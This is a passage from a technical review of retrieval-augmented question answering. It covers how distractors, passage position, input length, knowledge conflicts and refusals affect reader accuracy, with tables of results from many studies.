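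Claude and GPT-6 Astra used ColPali as the retriever and the Gemini models used ColQwen2, so the extra pages differed. That difference could explain a few points, but hardly 20. The prompt and image resolution were the same in both conditions, and the gap disappeared on single-page documents, where both conditions supply the same page.

On the 153 questions where the retriever missed a gold page, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra lost 35 to 39 points. These questions are only 15% of the total, but they lowered those models' overall scores by 5 to 6 points, compared with 2 to 4 points for all the questions with complete retrieval. Missed pages therefore cause most of the loss for these stronger readers, while extra pages cause most of it for the Gemini models, so the main bottleneck a study finds can depend on which model it tests.

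A good score with clean evidence does not predict how well a model handles extra pages. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Muse Glimmer 30B, an open model from Meta, scored 74.0% and 73.9% with gold pages, but 59.4% and 66.4% with three pages from the same retriever.

The strongest models still lost about 18 points when given only the gold pages. Much of this loss came from failing to read tables in images. Models did worst on tables from financial reports, where GPT-5.4 rose from 27.7% to 68.5% when Sourati and colleagues added a typed transcription of the table to the same pages.

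### Reader strength, collection size and number of facts

The table compares the studies. "Points lost" is 100 minus the score, so it includes abstentions and scoring errors. The two HotpotQA rows combine the results for sufficient and insufficient contexts, weighted by the proportions the rater found.

| Study and reader | Text searched | Evidence needed | Points lost, evidence supplied | Points lost, retrieved text |
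|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joren and colleagues, GPT-4o | Wikipedia | Usually two paragraphs | 28 | 35 |
| Joren and colleagues, Gemma 2 27B | Wikipedia | Usually two paragraphs | 36 | 51 |
| *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, 7B model | 2% of Wikipedia | One or two paragraphs | 85 (doubtful oracle) | 92 |
| Long and colleagues, GPT-4o mini | One user's conversations | One fact, sometimes its history | 19 (failed questions only) | 80 |
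| Banerjee and colleagues, GPT-5 | 609 news articles | Two to four facts | 18 | 40 |
| Song and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | 20 million tokens | One or more documents | 18 | 16 |
| Song and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | 250 million tokens | One or more documents | 18 | 27 |
| Sourati and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 | One PDF | Usually one page | 18 | 25 |
| Sourati and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | One PDF | Usually one page | 26 | 41 |
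| Sourati and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B | One PDF | Usually one page | 61 | 63 |

A weak reader such as Gemma 3 12B fails so often with perfect evidence that retrieval quality has little visible effect on its accuracy. A strong reader fails less often with the evidence supplied, so missing evidence accounts for a larger share of its remaining errors. In the one clean test of collection size, Song and colleagues found that a larger collection hurt the retriever but did not affect the reader. The number of facts a question requires also mainly affects retrieval. In Banerjee and colleagues' collection, the top 10 chunks contained one of the needed facts four times as often as they contained all of them. Sourati and colleagues' ColPali retriever put 85% of the gold pages in its top three when a question needed one page, and 70% when it needed more.

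Only Joren and colleagues' HotpotQA test searched all of Wikipedia with a reader of moderate strength, and its evidence labels come from a model. The other studies' results apply less directly to open-domain questions. Sourati and colleagues' retriever searches a single document known to contain the answer, which is far easier than searching Wikipedia, but reading numbers from an image is harder than reading them from text. In memory search, a model can't answer a question about a user's job from parametric knowledge, so it nearly always fails if the retriever misses the relevant session. By contrast, a current model may be able to answer Wikipedia questions without the evidence.

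The trend with collection size probably carries over, at least in direction. Karpukhin and colleagues' 21 million Wikipedia passages hold about 2.1 billion words, more than eight times as many as Song and colleagues' largest collection. But a fact often appears in several Wikipedia articles, which gives a retriever more than one chance to find it, while it may appear only once in a company's internal documents.

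## Failures caused by the surrounding text: distractors, position and length

Some readers answer correctly when they see only the supporting passage but fail when other text surrounds it. In Sourati and colleagues' test, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 points lower when it received one or two pages in addition to the gold ones. This comparison shows that the surrounding text caused the failures, but not which property of that text did.

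To find out whether distractors, position or length caused a failure, an evaluator has to change one of them and keep the others the same. The evaluator can test distractors by replacing passages on the question's topic with random ones, position by moving the supporting passage, and length by adding unrelated text.

### Distractors on the question's topic

A passage on the right topic often contains a name, date or number of the kind the question asks for. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice et al., 2024) gives the example of a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse. A passage about the colour of his wife Joséphine's horse matches almost every word of the question but doesn't answer it.

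*Detrimental Contexts in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Oh and Thorne, 2023) measured how much such passages harm Fusion-in-Decoder. The reader was given the gold passage for 2,539 questions from Natural Questions, and then up to four more passages. These were either random passages or ones that BM25 ranked highly but that didn't contain the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that became wrong.

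| Passages added | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Ranked highly by BM25 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 14.8 | 15.9 |

One passage on the question's topic hurt performance four times as much as four random passages did. Fusion-in-Decoder gets no information about the order of the passages, so position can't explain the difference.

Cuconasu and colleagues ran a similar test on four small language models, using 10,000 questions from Natural Questions. The topical passages were those a dense retriever ranked highest among passages without the answer. Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered 56.4% of the questions correctly when given only the gold passage. The next table shows its accuracy, in percent, with other passages added. The question always came at the end of the prompt, so a gold passage in last place was directly before it.

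| Passages added | Topical, gold first | Topical, gold in the middle | Topical, gold last | Random, gold first | Random, gold in the middle | Random, gold last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27.5 | 28.6 | 38.0 | 31.1 | 40.0 | 52.2 |
| 8 | 26.4 | 22.7 | 37.5 | 31.1 | 37.3 | 56.1 |
| 18 | 23.5 | 18.0 | 37.8 | 34.7 | 29.8 | 55.9 |

When 18 passages were added before the gold passage, the model scored 18 points lower if the added passages were topical than if they were random. The number of passages and the position of the gold passage were the same in both cases, so the topic of the added passages accounts for the gap.

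### Measuring how distracting a passage is

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, replace the two categories of topical and random with a score. They give a model a question q and one irrelevant passage p, and tell it to answer from the passage or output a fixed refusal. The distracting effect is

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(refusal | q, p)

If the model refuses with probability 0.03, the passage has a distracting effect of 0.97. The measure needs only the refusal probability, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. Its weakness is that a model may ignore the instruction and answer from parametric knowledge, which makes a harmless passage look distracting. Amiraz and colleagues use the score mainly to rank passages for the same question, since this error should affect them all about equally.

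They then put irrelevant passages next to the gold passage for questions from Natural Questions. Passages with an effect above 0.8 counted as hard distractors, and those below 0.2 as weak ones. The accuracy figures below are percentages averaged over both orders of the two passages.

| Model | Gold alone | Gold and a weak distractor | Gold and a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 |
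| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

One hard distractor lowered the scores of all seven models tested by 6 to 11 points. The 70-billion-parameter model lost 5.9 points and the 8-billion-parameter model lost 6.7, so size helped little. These models are from 2024, and stronger current ones may resist distractors better, as the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra did with Sourati and colleagues' extra pages.

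One of the questions asks which film has the song "On the Road Again". The gold passage says that Willie Nelson wrote it for *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor says that many people incorrectly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Given both passages, Falcon-3-3B, a small open model, answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The distractor's distracting effect was 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B but only 0.04 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Amiraz and colleagues found that models rank passages very similarly and conclude that distraction is mostly a property of the passage, but a single passage can affect two models very differently.

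The *Smokey and the Bandit* passage was synthetic. Amiraz and colleagues had a language model write several types of irrelevant passages. On average, the most distracting type stated a wrong answer with a disclaimer that it was uncertain, and the least distracting type only discussed a related topic. This suggests that topical passages do harm mainly because they tend to offer a wrong candidate answer. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) similarly reports that a model judging which documents to keep had more trouble rejecting passages that asserted a plausible wrong answer than passages taken from other questions.

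### Better retrievers and more convincing distractors

A retriever ranks passages by how well they seem to match the question, so an irrelevant passage near the top resembles a supporting one, and this resemblance can lead the reader to a wrong answer. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages at the top of the ranking were the most distracting. Adding a reranker consistently raised the average distracting effect of the irrelevant passages in the top five.

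Cuconasu and colleagues saw the same effect when they took distractors from ADORE, a retriever trained with hard negatives, which they hoped would avoid near misses. Llama 2's accuracy was 40.7% with one ADORE distractor, compared with 42.8% with one from the original retriever. With four distractors, the figures were 36.3% and 38.0%.

A better retriever finds more answers, but it can also return more convincing distractors, which reduce the gain in overall accuracy. Suppose a reader's accuracy is 0.75 when the answer is retrieved and 0.25 when it is not. If a new retriever raises answer recall from 0.70 to 0.80 and the reader's accuracy in each case stays the same, overall accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.65. If more convincing distractors lower the reader's accuracy on questions with retrieved answers to 0.70, overall accuracy reaches only 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.61.

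Such distractors are common in real search results. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, found at least one highly distracting passage in the top 10 for more than 60% of questions across three datasets.

Oh and Thorne tried to estimate how much accuracy a complete system loses because of such passages. They gave Fusion-in-Decoder the first passage from the retriever, then the first two, and so on up to 100, and recorded whether each answer was correct. With all 100 passages from DPR, the reader scored 52.5% on the development questions of Natural Questions. The score was 62.3% if a question counted as correct when any of the 100 inputs produced the right answer. The gap was also 9 to 10 points with two other retrievers.

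Oh and Thorne treat the gap as the gain available from removing harmful passages, which overstates that gain. The higher score counts the best of the reader's 100 attempts. In their test with the gold passage, this score also rose as they added passages without the answer, so some of the gap probably comes from lucky answers. A real filter would have to choose the right passages without knowing the answer, which Oh and Thorne found difficult even with the reader's attention scores.

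### The disputed benefit of random passages

*The Power of Noise* became known for the surprising finding that adding random passages to the input can improve accuracy. With the gold passage next to the question, adding 14 random passages raised Llama 2's accuracy from 56.4% to 58.6%. Adding four raised the accuracy of MPT, another small model, from 21.5% to 29.3%. When Cuconasu and colleagues replaced the gold passage with four retrieved ones, adding 15 random passages raised Llama 2's accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%, a relative gain of 35%. Reddit posts and strings of random words helped even more than random Wikipedia passages. The paper recommends retrieving a few documents and filling the rest of the input with random ones.

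One of the examples suggests a different explanation. The question was who owned the *Millennium Falcon* before Han Solo, and the gold passage says that Solo won it from Lando Calrissian. Llama 2 answered "Han Solo" when given only the gold passage and "Lando Calrissian" when random passages came before it. When a reader fails on one short, clear passage, the cause may be the prompt rather than the amount of text.

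The prompt limited answers to five tokens and offered a code for "no answer", and the output was cut off after 15 tokens. The prompt also did not use the chat format that some of the models were trained on. *The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) first reproduced the original results, then used the chat format, allowed 100 output tokens, and dropped both the five-token limit and the "no answer" code. The table gives accuracy, in percent, with the gold passage next to the question.

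| Model | Original setup, gold alone | Original setup, 14 random added | Revised setup, gold alone | Revised setup, 14 random added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon 3 | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

In the revised setup, adding random passages lowered every model's score by 0.2 to 2.6 points. Llama 3's large apparent gain in the original setup came from a drop in malformed answers. With the gold passage alone, 73.6% of its outputs contained placeholder text, such as a blank line to fill in, and adding random passages made such outputs less common.

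A second revised prompt, which let the model say it was unsure, gave more mixed results. With 14 random passages, Qwen2.5 rose from 76.1% to 78.4%, while Llama 2 fell by 5 points and the other three models fell slightly. Random passages may therefore help slightly with some combinations of model and prompt, but this is a poor basis for designing a system.

Mazuryk and colleagues did not rerun the topical passages with the revised prompt, so Llama 2's drop from 56.4% to 42.8% with one topical passage may also be overstated. The drop of 6 to 11 points that Amiraz and colleagues found with newer models is probably a better guide, and their passages were the most distracting ones. Before blaming the surrounding text for a failure, an evaluator should read some of the wrong outputs and check that the output limit didn't cut them off.

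### The position of the supporting passage

Nelson Liu and colleagues made position effects widely known in *Lost in the Middle* (2023). They gave a model a question from Natural Questions and a set of passages, typically 20, of which one contained the answer. The others were retrieved passages on the same topic. They varied only the position of the passage with the answer. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, highest when that passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. The drop was more than 20 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

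At the lowest points of the curve, GPT-3.5 did worse than it did with no passages at all. In *The Power of Noise*, MPT also did worse with passages, answering 12.1% of the questions correctly closed-book but only 10.0% when the gold passage was in the middle of eight topical ones. Such a system would have a negative recovered fraction in Xia's protocol, because the context hurt accuracy more than the evidence in it helped.

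Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper called *Lost in the Middle*, attribute the curve to the tasks models are trained on. Training on tasks that require recalling information from anywhere in a long input favoured the beginning, training on tasks that mostly need recent information favoured the end, and training on both produced the U shape. If this is right, the information in the middle is still available to the model, which would explain why better training could shrink the effect.

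*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li et al., 2026) repeated the test with newer models. It used 500 questions per language and 20 documents per question, with the gold document placed 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, 3.5 for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B. Most of the curves were still U-shaped. Gaps were sometimes larger in other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic.

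A gap of 2 points amounts to about ten of the 500 questions. Some gap between the best and worst of five positions would appear by chance even if position had no effect. The recurring U shape still suggests a small effect, but one much smaller than the drop of more than 20 points for GPT-3.5.

Part of the improvement may come from an easier test, however. Li and colleagues drew the other 19 documents at random from the same dataset, whereas Nelson Liu and colleagues used topical ones. In the table for Llama 2, with 18 added passages, the model was much more accurate with random passages than with topical ones, whether the gold passage was last or in the middle. Moving the gold passage from last to middle still lowered accuracy by 26 points among random passages, compared with 20 among topical ones. Testing current models with topical distractors would show how much of the old effect remains.

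Letting a model reason before it answers flattened the curve further. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning. Without reasoning, the model had failed to compare conflicting documents in 38% of them and had not picked out the most relevant document in 28%. The position test thus also measured trouble with distractors, even though the documents were random.

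Position also matters less when the retriever makes mistakes. Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) found that its effect was marginal with real search results, because a bad position reduces the influence of distracting passages as well as relevant ones. Arranging the passages according to a model's preferred positions did no better than shuffling them.

The pattern is less consistent for models that also read images. *Who is in the Spotlight* (2025) found a U-shaped curve in retrieval-augmented tests with text and images. *Lost at the End* (2026) found a preference for evidence at the beginning, and cites earlier work in which the direction of the bias varied between model families. Testing the reader with the gold passage in three or four positions takes little effort and is more reliable than assuming a U-shaped curve.

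### The length of the input

Long inputs can reduce accuracy even when they contain the evidence and nothing especially misleading. Early tests hid a sentence in a long text and asked about it in similar words. These tests were easy because the model could find the sentence by matching words from the question.

Banerjee and colleagues included a test of this kind, with inputs of 10,000 to a million characters. They placed two facts among thousands of unrelated one-sentence facts, for example that Himalaya Inc. launched a smart wearable called FitBand and that Himalaya Inc. is based in Mumbai. The question was "Which smart wearable was launched by a company based in Mumbai?" GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% correctly at every length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 93% and 100% on inputs of up to 700,000 characters. Length alone therefore reduced these models' accuracy very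 little when the question and the evidence shared words.

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) removes the words that the question and the hidden sentence share. In one example, the hidden sentence says that a character called Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is "Which character cannot eat Brandade?" The model has to know that brandade contains fish and connect this with the word "vegan". GPT-4o answered 99.3% of such questions correctly in short inputs but only 69.7% in inputs of 32,000 tokens. The hidden sentence and the question were the same in both, so the added text caused the decline.

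Banerjee and colleagues adapted NoLiMa to inputs of up to a million characters and asked models to name the lines that supported their answers. In one version they hid a second sentence explaining that brandade is a fish dish, so the input contained every fact needed to answer. Gemini 3 Flash cited the line about the fictional character 99.5% of the time, GPT-5 95.1%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64.6%, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, 26.1%. A missing citation doesn't prove that a model overlooked the line, but GPT-OSS-120B also answered correctly only 28% of the time.

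On inputs of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, asking for line numbers as well as the answer raised the answer accuracy of the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 points over asking for the answer alone. These models could evidently work out the answer once they had found the sentence, so much of their trouble was in finding it. GPT-OSS-120B did not benefit. The test used only 16 combinations of hidden sentence and position at each length, so the exact gains are uncertain.

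The retriever also struggles when the question and the evidence don't share words. For questions like the one about brandade, Banerjee and colleagues had to retrieve about 1,900 characters from a 10,000-character text to be sure of including the evidence. From a million-character text, they had to retrieve more than 202,000. A system therefore can't always shorten the reader's input without losing the evidence.

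Most open-domain systems work at the short end of this range. Twenty passages of 100 words come to about 12,000 characters, and at that size distractors are a bigger worry than length. Length matters more for agents that collect results from many searches and for systems that put a whole conversation history or document into the prompt.

### Moving the supporting passages to the front

Liao and colleagues studied all of these effects together by presenting the same evidence in different formats. They used the paragraphs supplied with each question in HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. One format kept the original order, and another put the supporting paragraphs before the distractors. A third contained only the supporting paragraphs, and a fourth contained the top five paragraphs from a ranking model.

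They fine-tuned a separate copy of the reader, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, for each format, using the same 4,000 questions each time. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original model unchanged. The table gives token F1 on 300 questions per dataset.

| Dataset | Original order | Top five | Support first | Support only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.780 | 0.768 | 0.806 | 0.796 |
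| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.782 | 0.663 | 0.822 | 0.844 |
| MuSiQue | 0.581 | 0.459 | 0.651 | 0.747 |

Moving the supporting text to the front raised F1 by 0.026, 0.039 and 0.070. Liao and colleagues repeated the comparison with two more training runs, and F1 rose every time. The average gains over the three runs were about 0.020, 0.045 and 0.051, so the main result for MuSiQue is somewhat high.

Removing the distractors as well raised F1 by another 0.096 on MuSiQue, which has the most distractors (16 to 18 of its 20 paragraphs). It made no clear difference on HotpotQA.

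One HotpotQA question asks for the lead character of the 1960s sitcom *Get Smart*, which also featured an American actress born in 1933. In the original order, distractors separate the two supporting paragraphs, one about a later *Get Smart* film and one about the actress, Barbara Feldon. The reader trained on that order answered "Agent 99", another character in the show. The reader trained with the supporting paragraphs placed first gave the correct answer, "Maxwell Smart". Both inputs contained the same paragraphs, so any test of what the retriever found would score them the same.

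Some MuSiQue inputs exceeded the reader's length limit, and putting the support first kept it from being cut off. But F1 still rose by 0.025, 0.027 and 0.075 when Liao and colleagues kept only the questions whose supporting text survived in both formats, so this protection doesn't explain the gain.

The harder problem is that each reader was trained on its own format. A reader that always sees the support first can learn to trust the first few paragraphs, which amounts to being told where the answer is. On inputs in the original order, readers trained this way had an F1 of only 0.659 on HotpotQA, 0.637 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 0.296 on MuSiQue. Readers trained on the original order scored 0.806, 0.809 and 0.573 when the support came first. The new order improved their F1 by about 0.026 on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA but not on MuSiQue, so the whole gain on MuSiQue depended on retraining.

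Liao and colleagues also tested the reader without fine-tuning, which is closer to how most current systems work. Putting the support first raised its F1 by 0.035, 0.049 and 0.097 on the three datasets, more than the fine-tuned readers gained. Given only the support, it scored 0.738, 0.689 and 0.557. The reader fine-tuned on the original order, with distractors, beat those scores on all three datasets. Part of that lead probably comes from learning to give short answers in the style that token F1 rewards. Still, the result suggests that training with distractors can help a reader as much as removing them.

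Position alone can't explain the results either. In a small test on HotpotQA with a 1-billion-parameter reader, F1 was 0.539 with the supporting paragraphs first, 0.443 with them last, 0.401 with them in the middle and 0.379 in the original order. The three rearrangements also grouped these paragraphs together, which may be why even the middle position scored slightly higher than the original order.

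Shortening the input to remove distractors helps only if the ranking is good enough to keep all the supporting paragraphs. On the 313 MuSiQue questions where the top five paragraphs included every supporting one, the reader trained on the short input scored 0.065 higher than the one that saw all 20 paragraphs. On the other 687, it scored 0.222 lower. The support-first format assumes a perfect ranking because it uses the annotators' labels.

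## Failures that remain with clean evidence: prior knowledge, refusal and combining facts

Readers still fail when they have the supporting passages and little misleading text. They may keep an answer they learned in training, decline to answer, fail to connect two facts, or make a mistake in the final step. Exact match scores all of these failures as zero, so an evaluator needs a different test for each.

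### When a trained answer overrides the text

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, designed the swap test that Setiawan later adapted. They replace every mention of the answer in a supporting passage with another name, then ask the question again. For "Who did US fight in world war 1?", the altered passage says the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. A reader that relies on the passage answers "Taiwan", while one that answers "Germany" is drawing on its training.

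In the main test, the substitute was another answer of the same type from the same dataset, so a place replaced a place and a date replaced a date. Longpre and colleagues counted only questions that the reader had answered correctly with the original passage. Let p_o be the share of these for which the reader still gives the original answer, and p_s the share for which it gives the substitute. The *memorization ratio* is

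M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

If a reader gives the original answer 20 times, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times, the ratio is 20/(20 + 50), or about 0.29. The 30 other answers do not affect it.

Their main reader was T5, the generative model behind Fusion-in-Decoder, trained on Natural Questions with one DPR passage per question. It rarely gave the substitute more than half the time, and it kept the original answer in up to 20% of cases. A version trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, kept it in up to 75%. Larger models relied on memory more. On questions that were in the training data or resembled ones that were, the ratio rose from under 15% with 60 million parameters to at least 50% with 11 billion.

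Much of this comes from how the reader is trained. When a training passage lacks the answer, the reader can reduce its loss only by recalling the answer, so it learns to ignore the text. Consistent with this, readers trained on worse retrieval results had higher ratios, and training on gold passages lowered them. Longpre and colleagues then added altered passages to the training data, and the ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. On unaltered development questions whose answers did not occur in the training set, exact match rose from 32.9% to 40.0%.

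An extractive reader had a memorization ratio close to zero, as expected. But on questions it had answered correctly before the swap, it picked something other than the substitute at least 15% of the time. Even replacing a name with an alias, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", led the generative reader to a different answer at least 15% of the time. So some of the changed answers came from the edit itself, not from a conflict with memory.

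*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) repeated the test with Fusion-in-Decoder. When the reader had trained on several passages and the retriever found the answer reliably, the ratio stayed below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA. It rose as answer recall fell. The high ratios reported in 2021 therefore resulted largely from training on a single, often unhelpful passage.

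### Current models and contradictory text

Current models usually follow a passage that contradicts their prior knowledge. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single conflicting passage at least 94% of the time, even on the facts they were most certain of. The paper suggests that models are less likely to follow crude swaps, such as Taiwan for Germany, because they look implausible. It cites 2024 work by Xie and colleagues in which models followed fluent contradictions 96% of the time.

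Facts that change or that people dispute are an exception. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a fact's changeability is a better predictor than its popularity of whether a passage will fail to change the model's answer. This is a problem for question answering, because systems most need retrieved text for facts that change.

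Banerjee and colleagues used their long-input questions about a vegan character to test contradictions. In the consistent version, a second hidden sentence correctly describes brandade as a fish dish. In the contradictory version, that sentence falsely describes falafel as containing minced lamb. The prompt limits the model to the text, so the correct answer is that the vegan can't eat falafel.

Average answer accuracy was 76.2% in the consistent version and 69.2% in the contradictory one. *Grounded accuracy*, which also requires the model to cite the right lines, fell from 49.9% to 44.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 16 points of answer accuracy, while Gemini 3 Flash lost none.

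Prior knowledge probably accounts for only part of the drop. A model that overlooks the sentence about the dish can still answer correctly if the dish is brandade, because it learned in training that brandade contains fish, but not if the dish is falafel. The citations fit this explanation. In the consistent version, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash cited the sentence about the dish at least 98% of the time, and the contradiction hurt them little. Sonnet 4.5 cited it only 21.4% of the time. Running the contradictory version with only the two sentences as input would show how much of the loss comes from prior knowledge overriding the text.

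The average gap between answer accuracy and grounded accuracy narrowed slightly under contradiction, from 26.3 to 25.2 points, although Banerjee and colleagues describe it as widening. It may have widened for individual models.

In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) found one direction in the model's internal activations along which they could push its answers toward the text or toward memory. A direction learned from simple factual conflicts also worked on tasks with retrieved documents, stored memories and rules to follow. They conclude that it reflects a general preference for external information. Strengthening this preference would help a reader that ignores good passages, but would also make it more likely to accept bad ones.

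### Following a passage that is wrong

A low memorization ratio does not mean that the answers are correct, because in the Longpre test an answer can be faithful to the text and still be false, such as "the United States fought Taiwan."

Setiawan tested three small models, each with five ways of deciding whether to answer, on questions paired with passages edited to contain an error. The models declined to answer in about 70% of the 7,980 responses. Of the 2,350 answers they gave, 59.6% repeated the planted error, 36.2% were wrong in some other way, and 4.3% were correct. Correct answers made up about 1% of all responses, although the models knew 12.0% of the answers closed-book. Misleading text can thus displace knowledge, as it did for the small model that lost two fifths of its known answers when given a passage containing the answer string.

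When the retrieved text and the model's memory disagree, the best policy depends on how often each is right. Suppose that in 100 conflicts the text is right 80 times, the memory 15 times, and neither 5 times. A reader that always follows the text gets 80 right, and one that always follows its memory gets 15. A reader that always chose the correct source when there was one would get 95, but it would need some sign of which source to trust in each case.

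Such signs are hard to find. Setiawan had the system decline to answer whenever the model was confident of a closed-book answer that differed from its answer based on the text. This cut the share of misleading questions it answered from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also rejected 49.8% of the answers that the models had got right from gold passages. The models' closed-book answers were usually wrong, so a disagreement was weak evidence against the passage.

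The wording of a passage can also mislead. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) tests a memory system that gives more weight to confidently phrased statements. In artificial tests where confident statements tended to be true, this system identified the current fact 100% of the time, compared with 67% for a system that kept the latest statement. When the false statements were the confident ones, the confidence-weighted system scored 0%.

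### Refusing when the answer is present

Some readers decline to answer even when they have the evidence. Singh tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 841 single-fact questions about long conversations from LoCoMo. Refusal despite relevant context was the most common failure. A judge model classed 154 responses (18%) this way, compared with 129 wrong answers and 29 cases where the system had not retrieved the information.

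Not all 154 refusals were mistakes. In 92 of them, at least 70% of the words in the reference answer occurred in the retrieved text. This is a loose version of the string test, so some of the 92 contexts may not have supported the answer, and some of the other 62 probably did.

Banerjee and colleagues tested models on questions about research papers. With all 11 papers in the input, five leading models each declined five to seven of the 38 answerable questions (13% to 18%). Three open-weight models received 150 answerable questions and 50 that the target paper does not answer. The table shows the percentage they declined when given all the papers and when given three retrieved paragraphs.

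| Model | Answerable, full papers | Answerable, three paragraphs | Unanswerable, full papers | Unanswerable, three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8.7 | 32.7 | 42.0 | 64.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 6.7 | 33.3 | 36.0 | 66.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 12.0 | 21.3 | 42.0 | 32.0 |

With the full papers, all three models declined some questions they could have answered and answered more than half of the questions they should have declined. With three retrieved paragraphs, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5.2 declined both kinds of question far more often. Many of the extra refusals on answerable questions were sensible, because the retriever had missed the paragraph with the answer. But the higher refusal rate also raised the scores on unanswerable questions, so retrieval looked about as good as the full papers when Banerjee and colleagues averaged over all the questions.

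Instructing a model to decline when the context is insufficient has a similar effect. Setiawan compared a prompt with and without this instruction on 3,000 responses to questions whose five passages were all gold. The instruction lowered the share of questions answered from 91.7% to 79.3%. In 378 cases the model answered without the instruction and declined with it. By exact match, about 205 (54.2%) of those lost answers were wrong and about 173 (45.8%) were right.

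On those questions, the instruction is worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong answer is worth at least 173/205, or 0.84, of a right one. The true threshold is higher, because exact match marks some acceptable answers wrong. The instruction also helped most models little when evidence was missing, because two of the three answered fewer than 4% of such questions without it. The third, Phi-4-mini, answered 26.7% of them on Natural Questions, and the instruction lowered this to 1.0%. An evaluator therefore has to measure refusals on both supported and unsupported questions, since a change that improves one rate often worsens the other.

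### Reading both passages without connecting them

*Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (Diehl and Lim, 2026) records several agents answering the 2WikiMultiHopQA question "Who is Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham's aunt?" One paragraph identifies Eleanor de Bohun as Humphrey's mother, and another identifies Mary de Bohun as Eleanor's sister, so Mary is his aunt.

Every run used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, and the three described here would all pass a retrieval test. One agent, which could retry using written notes on its earlier mistakes, read both relationships in all five attempts and answered "Eleanor de Bohun" each time. Another, which checked each step before taking it, had found both relationships after reading two paragraphs, but it then followed the father's relatives and unrelated branches of the family and answered "Lady Anne Neville" after 66 model calls. In a third run, the model also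 reached a wrong answer while searching, but a new call containing only the question and the collected text produced "Mary de Bohun".

The third run illustrates the method the paper is named after. An agent chooses which paragraphs to read and keeps notes on what it still needs. When it stops, a separate model call answers from the question and the original text, without the notes or the agent's own answer. Diehl and Lim tested this with GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. Of the 6,000 answers, 2,758 failed exact match. In 1,510 of those failures, the agent had read every paragraph annotators had labelled necessary. The table combines the two models, so each dataset has 2,000 answers.

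| Dataset | Failed exact match | All labelled paragraphs read | At least one missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 869 | 478 | 391 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 742 | 633 | 109 |
| MuSiQue | 1,147 | 399 | 748 |
| All | 2,758 | 1,510 | 1,248 |

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, 85% of the failures occurred after the agent had read all the paragraphs it needed, compared with 35% on MuSiQue. MuSiQue questions require up to four paragraphs out of 20, and the agent could read at most six.

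Some of the 1,510 answers are correct but worded differently from the reference answer. Diehl and Lim acknowledge this but do not count them. Their figures imply an average token F1 of about 0.34 for the 1,510, but this doesn't show how many are correct, because a wrong answer can score higher than a correct one. "Eleanor de Bohun" scores 0.67 against "Mary de Bohun", although it names the wrong woman, while "Tim Cook" scores only 0.4 against "Timothy Donald Cook".

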